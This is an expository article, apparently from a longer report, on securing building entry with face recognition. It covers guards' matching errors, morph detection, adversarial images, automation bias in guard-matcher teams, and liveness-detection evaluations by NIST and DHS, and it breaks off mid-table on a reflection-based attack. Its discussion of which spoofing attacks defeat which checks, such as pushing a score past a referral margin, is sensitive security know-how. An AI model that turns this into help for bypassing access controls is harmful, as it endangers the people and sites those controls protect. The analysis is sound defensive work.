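In most face-matching experiments, half the pairs show different people, whereas a guard may go for months without meeting an impostor. Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, tested people with mismatches in either 50% or 10% of pairs, using photos taken about a year and a half apart. People missed 25% of the mismatches at the higher rate and nearly 50% at the lower rate, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*.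 Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have also found it in baggage screening. It persisted when Papesh and Goldinger let people correct their answers, made them say how certain they were, or allowed them a second look.

The main explanation is that people become more willing to accept a doubtful pair. Two measures separate this willingness from the ability to tell faces apart. Let *H* be the share of genuine pairs that a person accepts, *F* the share of false pairs they accept, and *z* the function that turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

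*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*C* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

A higher *d*′ means the person is better at telling genuine pairs from false ones. *C*, the criterion, is a person's counterpart to a matcher's threshold. A person with a lower *C* requires less similarity before accepting a pair. But no one sets *C*, and it can drift without the guard noticing.

At their desks, the Sydney officers accepted 94% of genuine photos and 14% of false ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 2.6 and a *C* of about −0.24. If a guard with the same *d*′ became so lenient that half of all impostors got through, the guard would accept 99.6% of genuine employees and wrongly stop about 8 people each morning instead of 120. A guard who hears complaints every day and hasn't seen an impostor in years might understandably become this lenient, much as an owner might be tempted to lower a matcher's threshold.

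Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, found this shift in the criterion. Students judged 140 pairs of same-day photos, of which 20%, 50% or 80% were mismatches. When mismatches were rare, *C* fell but *d*′ hardly changed. In two further experiments, with photos taken at least six months or a year apart, the effect was stronger and people also became worse at telling matches from mismatches. Feedback made the problem worse, perhaps because it confirmed to people that almost every ID was genuine.

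The low-prevalence effect doesn't always appear. In another series of experiments, people detected mismatches equally well whether these made up 2% or half of the pairs. Nobody has measured the effect at the rates expected at a building, perhaps one impostor in many thousands of entries, so the figure of 50% missed is only a rough guide to how many impostors guards would miss.

In their 2021 study, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson tested whether professionals are immune. They ran three online experiments, the largest with 1,462 people. Just over a third of these worked in security, checking IDs at bars or controlling access as police officers, border officers or guards. In the two larger experiments, each participant compared 100 passport photos with videos of people turning their heads. The photo and video showed different people in 10%, 50% or 90% of the pairs.

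The professionals showed the low-prevalence effect as strongly as everyone else. Bar staff, who probably see more false IDs than guards do, had no advantage. Among the 403 professionals who checked IDs in their current job, years of experience, days of training and time spent checking IDs in a shift did not predict how many false IDs they accepted. Only the use of digital aids at work did, and the professionals who used them accepted more false IDs.

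The participants reported their own occupations and took the test on a computer, where accepting an impostor had no consequences. Weatherford and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have treated the test as separate from their work. If they had carried over the expectation from their jobs that almost every ID is genuine, they should have done worse than the public.

Guards may make more errors during a long shift. Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues found in *Face matching in a long task* (2015) that accuracy fell during prolonged testing, and that neither rest breaks nor moving people to another room prevented the decline.

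### Finding morphs by eye

The photo on a borrowed badge shows somebody else, but a morphed photo is partly the visitor's own face, so a guard will find the mismatch harder to notice.

*The Influence of the Other-Race Effect on Susceptibility to Face Morphing Attacks* (Mallick, Parde and colleagues, 2022) compared people and a face recognition network on the same 64 pairs of pictures. Sixty students, half white and half East Asian, rated how sure they were that each pair showed one person. No one told them about the morphs. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen genuine pair would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. With morphs, this figure fell from 84% to 73% for the students and from 100% to 89% for the network.

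Both groups of students found morphs of the other group's faces especially hard, although they had done equally well on ordinary photos of both groups. The network still did better than the students on morphs, but the test measured how well it ranked the pairs and set no threshold for accepting a match. A morph can rank below most genuine pairs and still score above the threshold at a gate.

Warning people about morphs can help. Mallick and colleagues cite an experiment in which people accepted 68% of equal blends of two faces when they knew nothing about morphing, and 21% after a warning. However, those morphs had visible flaws, and later studies with better morphs found little or no benefit from training.

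*Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest test of professionals. The researchers made morphs by blending photos of two people of similar age, sex and ethnicity, and two specialists retouched them to remove double outlines around the irises and similar traces. Some of the pictures were also printed and scanned. In one experiment, 469 professionals from more than 40 countries, mostly government identity checkers, saw a trusted photo next to a suspect one and decided whether the suspect photo was a morph. 103 students did the same. In a second experiment, 410 of the professionals judged suspect photos without a trusted photo for comparison. All participants could zoom in and take breaks.

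| Occupation | Correct with a trusted picture | Correct with the photo alone |
|---|---|---|
| Face comparison experts | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Document examiners, second line | 68.6% | 62.6% |
| Document examiners, third line | 65.7% | 61.5% |
| Border guards | 64.7% | 55.2% |
| Passport, visa and ID case handlers | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| ID experts | 63.1% | 57.2% |
| Document examiners, first line | 60.8% | 57.6% |
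| Students | 56.9% | not tested |

Second-line and third-line examiners handle the harder cases. The paper gives the same two figures for border guards as for people in other occupations, so one of those entries may be a copying error.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because two thirds of the photos in the second experiment were morphs. Anyone who called every picture a morph would have got 67% right, which is higher than the average for any of these occupations. The paper's breakdown of the first experiment lists 384 comparisons with a morph and only 16 between genuine photos, so the scores there mostly measure how many morphs people caught. People missed between 35% and 39% of the morphs, depending on how the researchers processed the pictures, and wrongly called more than a third of the genuine digital photos morphs. At a real gate, where morphs are rare, guards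 would probably flag fewer photos and so miss more morphs.

Training in face comparison made no clear difference. With a trusted picture, people with no training got 62.8% right, and those with more than five years of it got 62.5%. The face comparison experts did better as a group, and 12 of the 44 scored above 90%, so here too individual ability seems to vary more than training can explain.

Scores rose during the first experiment, from 57.5% over the first hundred pairs to 69.5% over the last hundred. Godage and colleagues take this as a sign that practice on many examples could work as training. But participants saw their score after each hundred pairs, and with so few genuine photos in the test, they could have raised it just by answering "morph" more often. They may also have learned to recognise the faces, since the 400 comparisons used only 48 people. Neither kind of learning would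 help a guard check a new face at the gate. Godage and colleagues could not draw the same conclusion about practice from the second experiment, which used single photos.

The researchers also tested two detection programs on the pairs that included a trusted picture. One caught every morph and wrongly flagged only 4% to 6% of genuine photos, while the other called everything a morph. The first did far better than the average professional on these pictures, but an organisation that bought the second would have been better off relying on its own staff.

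### Whether people perceive adversarial changes

Morphs fool people and matchers for similar reasons, because the blended face resembles both of its sources. Adversarial noise seems different, since it can completely change a network's answer while the picture looks the same to a person. Three groups of researchers have studied whether such noise also affects people, but none of them used pictures of faces.

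Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, showed people abstract patterns that look meaningless but that a network had confidently labelled as everyday objects. Each pattern came with two labels, the network's and one picked at random from the other patterns' labels, and people guessed which one the network had chosen. Random guessing would be right half the time, and 98% of the participants did better than that. In another experiment, with handwritten digits altered to make a network misread them, people guessed better than chance which wrong digit the network had reported.

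Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that counting the people who do better than chance hides how weakly people agree with the machine, because someone who is right 55% of the time can count as much as someone who is right 95% of the time. They found that agreement varied greatly between pictures and depended on which labels people could choose from. For example, a pattern of orange and white stripes might suggest a traffic cone when the alternative is a bagel, but few people would call it a cone unprompted. Participants were also guessing what a machine had answered, which they could do by reasoning about colours and shapes without seeing the object in the picture.

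In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) asked people for their own impressions of altered images. They made two altered copies of a photograph, such as one of a vase. Networks would tend to take one copy for a cat and the other for something else, such as a truck. People looked at the two copies side by side for as long as they liked and chose the more cat-like one. Neither copy looks like a cat, so the choice feels arbitrary, but people chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than they would by chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

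This is better evidence that people pick up something from the noise, because the copies differed systematically only in the direction of the change. But the effect was small. It appeared when people had to choose between two nearly identical pictures with a particular category in mind, and nobody mistook the vase for a cat. The researchers had designed the changes to mislead several networks at once, which may favour changes that resemble real features of a cat, so noise designed for a single matcher might affect people less.

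Noise this faint would probably not persuade a guard that a reference photo shows a different person, although this is an inference from objects to faces. At most, it might change a decision that was already very close. The guard would probably not notice the noise.

### Where guards and matchers fail differently

A guard can stop an outsider who relies on hidden noise in a photo without seeing the noise. If employee 1147 enrols a photo with noise that makes it match an outsider, the photo still looks like employee 1147 to a guard. The outsider at the gate doesn't, unless the two happen to look alike. The same applies to the McAfee picture and to an outsider who wears patterned glasses and carries a stolen badge. Even if the frames look ordinary, the wearer's face is still not the one on the badge.

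No single experiment has tested both guards and a matcher on all of these cases, so the table combines separate tests. The last column gives the basis for each entry about guards.

| Person at the gate | Guard | Matcher | Basis for the guard's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike with a borrowed badge | Often accepts | Usually rejects | Tests of officers and cashiers |
| Outsider whose accomplice enrolled an altered photo | Probably rejects if the two look different | May accept | Inference |
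| Outsider in patterned glasses with a stolen badge | Probably rejects if the two look different | May accept | Inference |
| Outsider who shares a morph with a similar-looking employee | Often accepts | Usually accepts | Tests on computer screens |
| Employee with an old photo | Often rejects | Usually accepts | Tests on computer screens |

Identical twins probably belong with the morphs, since both matchers and strangers find them hard to tell apart.

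A guard's check gives only weak assurance that a mismatched photo will be rejected. The London cashiers accepted 35% of cards showing somebody who didn't look like the shopper, even though they knew they were taking part in a test. An attacker can also choose an accomplice who looks similar, which would make the altered photo more likely to get past both the guard and the matcher. Supervised enrolment is a better defence than the guard against that combination.

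The guard also has to see the right picture. The photo printed on a badge may differ from the reference photo in the database, and a guard who sees only a green light has nothing to compare with the visitor's face.

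## Guards working with a face matcher

An operator can give the guard a screen that shows the reference photo, the live image and the matcher's verdict. The guard then has to catch the matcher's mistakes. In experiments, people who saw an accurate matcher's verdict did better than people who didn't, but on average they did worse than the matcher alone.

### What two independent checks could achieve

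Suppose a matcher wrongly accepts 5% of impostors, perhaps because they carry the badges of people they resemble, and a guard wrongly accepts 14%, as the Sydney passport officers did. If the door opens only when both accept, and their mistakes are unrelated, the share of impostors who get in is

0.05 × 0.14 = 0.007

or 0.7%. If the guard always follows the verdict, the share is 5% and the guard adds nothing.

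Requiring both the matcher and the guard to accept each person also turns away more employees. If the matcher wrongly rejects 1% of them and the guard 6%, together they reject 6.9%. That is 139 of the 2,000 people who arrive each morning, compared with 20 for the matcher alone.

Electronic passport gates do something closer to the reverse. An officer monitors the gates, and travellers whom a gate rejects or cannot process go to an officer for a manual check, according to Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. This rescues nearly all the genuine travellers, but if the officer decides afresh, an impostor gets a second chance:

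0.05 + 0.95 × 0.14 = 0.183

| Who decides | Impostors admitted | Genuine people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher alone | 5% | 1% |
| Guard alone | 14% | 6% |
| Both must accept | 0.7% | 6.9% |
| Guard rechecks only those the matcher rejected | 18.3% | 0.06% |

A better matcher hardly improves results under the last rule. The European border agency Frontex requires gates to accept fewer than 0.1% of impostors, but with a matcher that met this standard, the officer would still let in about 14% of impostors.

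The 0.7% is probably too low for lookalikes, because people and matchers tend to find the same faces difficult. Carragher and Hancock compared a matcher's similarity scores with the share of people who judged each pair correctly. The correlation was 0.56 for genuine pairs and −0.27 for false ones, so fewer people tended to spot a false pair when the matcher scored it as more similar. If a guard accepted 40% of the impostors who got past the matcher, instead of 14%, the share admitted would be 2%.

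The guard's mistakes could be almost unrelated to the matcher's when an outsider relies on an altered enrolment photo and doesn't resemble the employee, as long as the guard compares the faces independently of the matcher's verdict.

### How a verdict shifts a guard's judgement

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether people can ignore a verdict when comparing faces. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper questionnaire with 12 difficult pairs of faces, and later excluded 33 people who had misjudged pairs of celebrities. Some volunteers saw no verdicts. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people" and were told that the labels came from a computer or from another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels were right only half the time.

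People accepted 25% of false pairs labelled "same", 17% of those labelled "different" and 19% of those with no label. For genuine pairs, they accepted 72%, 66% and 70%, in the same order. The labels had no clear effect on *d*′, so people told the faces apart about as well with or without them. But the criterion *C* was 0.27 with "different" labels and only 0.05 with "same" labels, so a "same" label made people more lenient. For doubtful pairs, the label could move an answer from "not sure" to "somewhat certain".

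It made no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a human, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone (18%) than a computer's (8%).

A difference of eight percentage points is not large, but these labels were no more accurate than chance. A guard who has watched a matcher be right for months would have more reason to follow it. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann that supports this. After a round in which every verdict was correct and people received feedback on their answers, they accepted more of the wrong verdicts that followed. Verdicts also influenced people told to ignore them.

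Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to go along with a machine. It seems to be stronger when the faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that the algorithm's verdicts affected people's ratings more when the faces were masked. An attacker who covers part of the face may therefore make the guard rely more on the matcher.

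### Teams that did worse than the matcher alone

People also make the opposite mistake, which researchers call disuse, when they overrule a reliable machine that is right. Carragher and Hancock measured both mistakes in five experiments with 608 people recruited online. Everyone first judged 84 pairs of faces without help. In the second half, 378 people saw a verdict with each pair, while the other 230 continued without one and did not improve.

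Two later studies used a similar method: *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) and *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025). The table shows the share of pairs judged correctly.

| Experiment | People shown verdicts | Matcher alone | People alone | People with verdicts |
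|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, verdict only | 53 | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Carragher and Hancock, verdict and similarity score | 48 | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Carragher and Hancock, less accurate matcher | 45 | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Carragher and Hancock, very poor matcher | 46 | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Carragher and Hancock, matcher wrong on easy pairs | 38 | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
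| Carragher and Hancock, matcher wrong on hard pairs | 47 | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| Carragher and colleagues | 160 | 95.0% | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Hua and colleagues | 129 | 92.3% | 65.3% | 78.9% |

In the first experiment, the matcher got 2 of the 84 pairs wrong. The average person who saw its verdicts got about 14 wrong, so at least 12 of those mistakes were on pairs the matcher had judged correctly. The researchers had truthfully told people that the matcher would be correct 97.6% of the time.

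The same people also followed wrong verdicts. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 5 percentage points lower on genuine pairs and 15 points lower on false ones than when people judged the same pairs without help.

Carragher and Hancock expected people to do better than the matcher if its mistakes were obvious. They made it give wrong verdicts on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. The wrong verdicts still made people less accurate on those pairs, and their overall accuracy improved no more than that of people whose matcher was wrong on the hardest pairs.

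The very poor matcher did no harm, even in a further experiment where people knew only that it would be right on "most" pairs. People can apparently sense whether a matcher is good, but they cannot tell which of a good matcher's verdicts are wrong.

The matcher in these experiments had made no mistakes on the faces Carragher and Hancock used, so they created some by reversing correct verdicts. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), Mueller, Hancock and colleagues used a matcher's unaltered output, and only 16 of the 160 face pairs showed different people. They told participants that about 10% of the pairs would be mismatches and that the matcher had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. One group of 54 saw the matcher's similarity scores, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

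The matcher judged every pair correctly, so anyone who always followed it would have had a perfect score, but nobody did. Both groups improved by about the same amount. People's general trust in AI was unrelated to how much they improved, and those who were better at the task without help also made better use of the matcher. Because the matcher was never wrong, this experiment measures only disuse, the failure to follow correct advice, and does not test whether people would catch a real mistake.

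Kokje and colleagues used a matcher that made its own mistakes, a version of FaceNet that was right on 92.9% of pairs. In their first experiment, 94 students did 19.3% better when the matcher's verdict was right than when it was wrong, and they did worse with a wrong verdict than with none. On average, they were again less accurate than the matcher. These results are useful confirmation from a separate laboratory, since Carragher and Hancock had also worked on the 2024 and 2025 studies.

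All these participants were students or members of the public, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. The little evidence on professionals doesn't suggest that they do better. Carragher and Hancock cite a test of one-to-many searches in which people had to pick the right face, if it was there, from eight that a matcher had returned. Passport officers who used such software daily made mistakes in more than half the trials, as did students.

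### Stated accuracy, display and time pressure

Showing a vendor's accuracy figure on the guard's screen seems to make little difference to the guard's performance. Kokje and colleagues showed people verdicts from the same matcher, described as 95% accurate, 70% accurate, or of unknown accuracy. People did best when the accuracy was unknown, but the three results were too close to tell apart. With accuracy unknown, 40 of the 94 participants beat the matcher. However, 30 of them also beat it without seeing its verdicts, so easy pictures explain much of their success.

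In a second experiment, 78 people judged blocks of 40 pairs in which 50%, 10% or 5% were false. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly, although people were more inclined to answer "match" when false pairs were rare. But the 10% block contained only four false pairs and the 5% block only two, too few to show whether people miss more impostors when impostors are rare.

Showing the similarity score might help guards notice when the matcher's result is uncertain, and in the study by Mueller and colleagues it partly did. People who saw only a yes-or-no verdict became more inclined to accept pairs, and their confidence changed by about the same amount however close the call was. Those who saw the scores changed their confidence less on borderline pairs and were less inclined to accept a false one.

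When Kokje and colleagues showed 75 people the score as well as the verdict, accuracy rose by only 1.13%. The gain came entirely from pairs where the verdict was right, while wrong verdicts misled people about as much as before. The scores also made people more certain of their answers. Kokje and colleagues think a score shown alone makes people weigh the evidence, whereas a score next to a verdict mostly makes the verdict more convincing. This explanation fits the results of both studies, though they also used different faces and matchers.

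Guards rarely have as long as these participants did. Hua and colleagues showed 129 people each pair of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. People judged the pair, saw the matcher's verdict and then gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The verdict helped most at 2 seconds, and final accuracy was similar at all three speeds, between 77.6% and 79.8%. A matcher can therefore make up for much of the accuracy a guard loses by hurrying.

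When the matcher's verdict was wrong, people's accuracy fell by 44% of its initial level at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. The differences were not statistically significant, but each speed had only two wrong verdicts, so rushing may well make people easier to mislead.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

The obvious remedy is to hide the verdict until the guard has made a decision. Hua and colleagues' participants did exactly that, and wrong verdicts still affected them. Their results for all three speeds show how much:

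- People changed 1,513 wrong answers to agree with a correct verdict.
- They changed 138 right answers to agree with a wrong verdict, out of 774 judgements in which the verdict was wrong.
- About 2,120 answers were still wrong at the end. Even if people had gone along with every wrong verdict, at least 1,350 of these would have been cases where the verdict was right.

When the matcher's verdict was wrong, people gave up a correct answer in 33% of cases if they had called it a guess, but in only 7% if they had been certain. Committing to an answer before seeing the matcher's verdict therefore mainly protects guards who are sure of their answer.

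Kokje and colleagues tested ways of holding back the verdict in three further experiments (*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, 2026). People saw the verdict or the similarity score only if they asked for it, or saw the verdict only if it contradicted their first answer. They followed fewer wrong verdicts but also disregarded more correct ones. Holding back the verdict could still suit an operator who worries more about attackers than about delays.

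Carragher and Hancock suggest never showing the guard the verdict and combining the two judgements mathematically instead. If *m* is the matcher's rating and *g* the guard's, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the combined rating is

*w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *g*

where the weight *w* reflects how accurate each has been in the past. Earlier studies found that such averages can be more accurate than either the person or the matcher alone. But an attacker who gets a very high score from the matcher can outweigh the guard. With *w* = 0.7, a matcher's rating of 0.9 and a guard's of 0.3 combine to 0.72, and a door that opens at 0.5 would let the attacker in. Carragher and Hancock say the guard would still need a way to flag glaring errors, which in this case means a veto.

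Choosing the right guards may help more than changing the screen. In the 2024 study by Carragher and colleagues, 74 of 160 people equalled or beat the matcher's 95% accuracy, and 15 of them were right every time. These 74 had also done better than the rest without the matcher's help. People who trusted the matcher more tended to do better with it. The 130 people who said they trusted it improved more than the 30 who didn't, but when it was wrong, they were right only 53% of the time, compared with 67% for the other 30. The faces in this test were fairly easy to match, so fewer people might beat a matcher at a real gate.

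### Referring only borderline scores

A guard who checks everyone will mostly see correct verdicts. Kokje and colleagues suggest that the system could decide the clear cases itself and refer only uncertain ones to a person. For a threshold *T* and a margin *b*, such a rule would be

- score above *T* + *b*: open the door
- score between *T* − *b* and *T* + *b*: ask the guard
- score below *T* − *b*: keep the door shut

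Their data support this for ordinary mistakes, because most of the pairs that FaceNet got wrong scored close to its threshold. If the guard at the lobby gate handled only scores from 0.3 to 0.5, the referrals would be a few badly photographed employees and the rare stranger who scores 0.45.

An attacker's score can be far above the threshold. The ideal morph described earlier scores 0.77 against both people, so this door would open for either of them without the guard seeing them. Someone who holds up a good picture of an employee could score as high as the employee. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples of a patch worn at enrolment, the threshold was 0.24 and the two outsiders scored 0.43 and 0.31. With a margin of 0.1, the guard would see only the outsider who scored 0.31.

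An attacker who alters a photo by computer can also aim for a score of *T* + *b* instead of *T*. This takes a larger change to the photo, so the rule makes the attack somewhat harder. Widening the margin enough to catch a score of 0.77 would send most employees to the guard.

None of the experiments in the table used faces that someone had altered to mislead a matcher, and neither did those of Howard, Mueller or Kokje and their colleagues. They also included few, if any, wrong verdicts with scores far from the threshold. To stage an error, Carragher and Hancock usually picked the pairs closest to the threshold, and where people could see the scores, the wrong verdicts had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, with the threshold at 0.50. With an altered photo, a guard could see a score of 0.8. That might well reassure a guard who had doubts about the face, since people in Mueller and colleagues' study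 became more confident as the score rose.

The closest thing to such a test is the experiment in which the matcher was wrong on easy pairs. Some of these pairs showed two people whom at least 94% of participants could tell apart without help, which is similar to the case of an outsider who doesn't resemble the employee. Some people who saw the matcher's verdict of "same" on these pairs were still persuaded by it.

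An operator could instead have the guard check a random sample of entries, whatever their scores, without seeing the matcher's verdict. None of these studies tried this, but it looks promising against attacks that depend on repeated visits. If the guard checks 1 entry in 20 and catches 86% of impostors, an outsider with an altered enrolment photo has a 4.3% chance of being caught on each visit, and about a 58% chance over 20 visits. The guard would make 100 checks each morning and, at the Sydney officers' error rate, wrongly stop about 6 employees.

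## Detecting prints, masks and reflected faces

A guard at the gate would notice a visitor holding a photograph up to the camera. At an unattended door, presentation attack detection has to catch this, because the face matcher will accept a good print of an enrolled employee.

### What gives a fake face away

Detectors rely on four main kinds of clue:

- Texture. A print consists of ink dots and a screen of glowing pixels, and neither looks quite like skin up close.
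- Depth. Paper and screens are flat. A special sensor can measure this, or a network can estimate it from an ordinary picture.
- Motion. People blink and make small movements, while a print moves as one stiff sheet.
- Response to a prompt. The system can ask the person to blink or turn their head, or change the light and check how the face looks. A video recorded in advance won't match a request the attacker couldn't predict.

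No single clue reveals every fake. The face in a replayed video blinks, but the image is flat. A flexible silicone mask has the depth of a real head and moves with the wearer, so the detector has to recognise that its surface isn't skin. Cao, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) that developers train depth-estimating networks on example pictures, labelling the fakes as having no facial depth.

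Passive methods analyze pictures the camera has already taken, often without the person noticing. An operator can add them to an existing camera or run them on a photo taken elsewhere. Active methods need the person to respond to a prompt, or the device to change the lighting while it takes the picture. They give an attacker more to imitate but take longer.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

The standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines two error rates for a detector, a miss rate that it abbreviates as APCER and a false-alarm rate that it abbreviates as BPCER:

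APCER = attacks accepted as genuine / all attacks of the same type

BPCER = genuine presentations flagged as attacks / all genuine presentations

The detector scores how suspicious each picture looks and flags those above a threshold, so moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other, as with a matcher.

Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, give two figures for each detector. The first is the share of attacks it misses when it flags 1% of genuine pictures, which they consider more relevant for automatic gates, where nearly everyone is honest. The second is the share of genuine pictures it flags when it misses 1% of attacks, which matters more for uses such as access to a bank account.

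At the lobby gate, an intruder's chance of getting in with a good print of an employee's face is close to the detector's miss rate, because the matcher will nearly always accept the face. If the intruder wears a mask that only roughly resembles the employee, the matcher may still reject it even when the detector misses it.

### Easy and hard attacks in NIST's 2023 test

Ngan and her colleagues at NIST tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 pictures of attacks and 21,000 genuine ones. All the algorithms tried to detect impersonation, and 27 also tried to detect evasion, NIST's word for dodging. The nine types of attack were all publicly documented, so developers could have prepared for them. NIST named only the three types that several developers detected well: photos on paper or a screen, flexible silicone masks, and ordinary protective face masks. It withheld the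 rest to discourage developers from tuning their software to them.

The table shows the share of impersonation attacks that algorithms missed at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Attack | Best algorithm | Tenth-best algorithm | Four algorithms combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print or screen, edges and hands visible | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Print or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% | 0% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 6% | 0% |
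| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 42% | 0.6% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 47% | 0.4% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 59% | 10% |

The best algorithm differed from row to row, so no single product achieved all the figures in the first column. Most algorithms did far worse than the best ones. On type 1, half of the 82 algorithms missed at least 90% of the attacks.

The two rows for prints and screens use the same pictures, but one row uses zoomed-in versions that cut out the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it. Every algorithm made more errors on the zoomed pictures, so the detectors' success had depended partly on what surrounded the face. The zoomed figures are more relevant to a gate that crops its pictures tightly.

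An algorithm's rank could also depend heavily on the chosen false-alarm rate. One algorithm failed to process 1.6% of the genuine pictures, and NIST counted each failure as an alarm. Its false-alarm rate therefore could not fall to 1%, so it was ranked at that rate as if it had missed every attack. When NIST instead allowed it to miss 1% of type 1 attacks, it flagged 6.9% of genuine pictures, the lowest share of any algorithm.

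To combine four algorithms, Ngan and colleagues simply added up their scores for each picture:

combined score = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄

On type 1, each of the four algorithms missed between 7% and 18% of attacks on its own, but combined they missed only 0.4%. They must have missed mostly different pictures, so when one was wrong, the others' results outweighed its error. The gain on type 4 was much smaller, probably because two of the four were poor at detecting it, missing 42% and at least 59%. The researchers picked algorithms that had already done well in the same test, so a buyer who combined four products might gain less.

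Evasion was harder to detect than impersonation. The best evasion detector missed 5% of the silicone masks, while the best impersonation detector missed none in the same pictures. For type 4, the best evasion detector missed 62%. Combining four algorithms cut that to 26%, but compared with the best single algorithm, it raised the miss rate from 0% to 4% for one undisclosed type and from 6% to 15% for zoomed-in prints and screens. When one algorithm is much better than the rest at detecting a particular fake, averaging it with the others can make detection worse.

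Some algorithms did better with video than with a still picture, as one would expect if they use motion. One algorithm's miss rate fell from 12% to 6% with video, but another's rose from 1% to 4%. The impersonation test had only 79 attack videos, so differences of this size could easily be chance. False alarm rates varied with race and sex for some algorithms, but no group had consistently higher rates.

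The algorithms date from early 2023, so current products are probably better. NIST also ran them on stored pictures, without depth or infrared sensors and without prompts, so the test left out much of what a purpose-built face reader can do.

### The Homeland Security results of 2026

In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security tested active and passive systems in its Remote Identity Validation Rally, and the results became public in March 2026. According to the vendor Paravision (2026), the test used 645 volunteers and several models of smartphone. The attacks fell into three classes by effort. Class A covered printouts and screen replays, Class B covered masks and cut-out photos, and Class C covered fakes that needed special hardware or more money.

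Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive systems met the threshold for false alarms, but only one met the threshold for missed attacks. Of the six active systems, two met the false-alarm threshold and three met the missed-attack threshold. Only one system of each kind met every threshold. The false-alarm threshold was 5%. The missed-attack threshold must have been at least 3.3% and below about 14%, because a system that missed 3.3% of attacks passed and the second-best passive system, which missed about 14%, failed.

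The three vendors with the best results all made them public.

| System | Attacks missed | False alarms | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io, active | 0% | 6% | 18 seconds |
| Idemia, active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | 0.5% or less | 2.3 seconds |

Paravision and Identy.io each announced that they had led the field, and there was some support for both claims. Paravision compared itself with Idemia's system, the only active one to meet every threshold. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* points out that Identy.io's system caught more attacks than either but narrowly missed the threshold for false alarms. Its 6% false alarm rate would stop 120 employees at the lobby gate each morning, compared with at most 10 for Paravision's system.

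The times aren't directly comparable, because an active system's time covers the whole procedure with a real user, while a passive system's covers only the analysis of a picture already taken. Even so, 18 seconds for each of 2,000 employees would add up to 10 hours of gate time every morning, though someone opening a bank account on a phone would barely notice an 18-second wait.

The test also doesn't settle whether prompts work better than passive analysis. The vendor's announcement, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), describes the system's detection as entirely passive, with no gestures, although it competed as an active system. The active systems all controlled how the phone took the picture, which may explain some of their advantage in catching attacks.

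The false-alarm rate varied by phone. Identy.io's rate was 3.4% on Android phones and about 6% on iPhones. According to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*, a passive system from ID R&D missed no attacks in the department's previous round. It met the false-alarm limit, then 3%, on both Android phones but not on the iPhone. The rate is likely to change again if an owner fits the same software to a fixed camera in a lobby.

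More expensive fakes weren't always harder to catch. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* describes a passive system that stopped every Class C attack but still failed the threshold for missed attacks, so it must have let through some of the cheaper ones. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* reports that several systems were vulnerable to Class A attacks, the simplest kind. That is worse than NIST's 2023 results for prints and screens would suggest, at least for the leading algorithms, though the two tests used different pictures and fakes.

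### A second face in the reflection

In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) of the University of Notre Dame tested an attack that was in neither evaluation. It borrows from Pepper's Ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion. A reflection adds another person's face to the scene before the light reaches the camera, so the camera records two faces blended together. The paper concludes that the attack can get past a matcher, a liveness detector and a morph detector at the same time, but its results support a weaker conclusion.

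Researchers recorded videos of 100 faces with reflections of varying strength and ran five open-source matchers on 8,482 frames. The table shows how often each matcher accepted the blended image as the reflected person, or as a third person not in the picture, at two false match rates.

| Matcher | Reflected person, at 5% | Third person, at 5% | Reflected person, at 1% | Third person, at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
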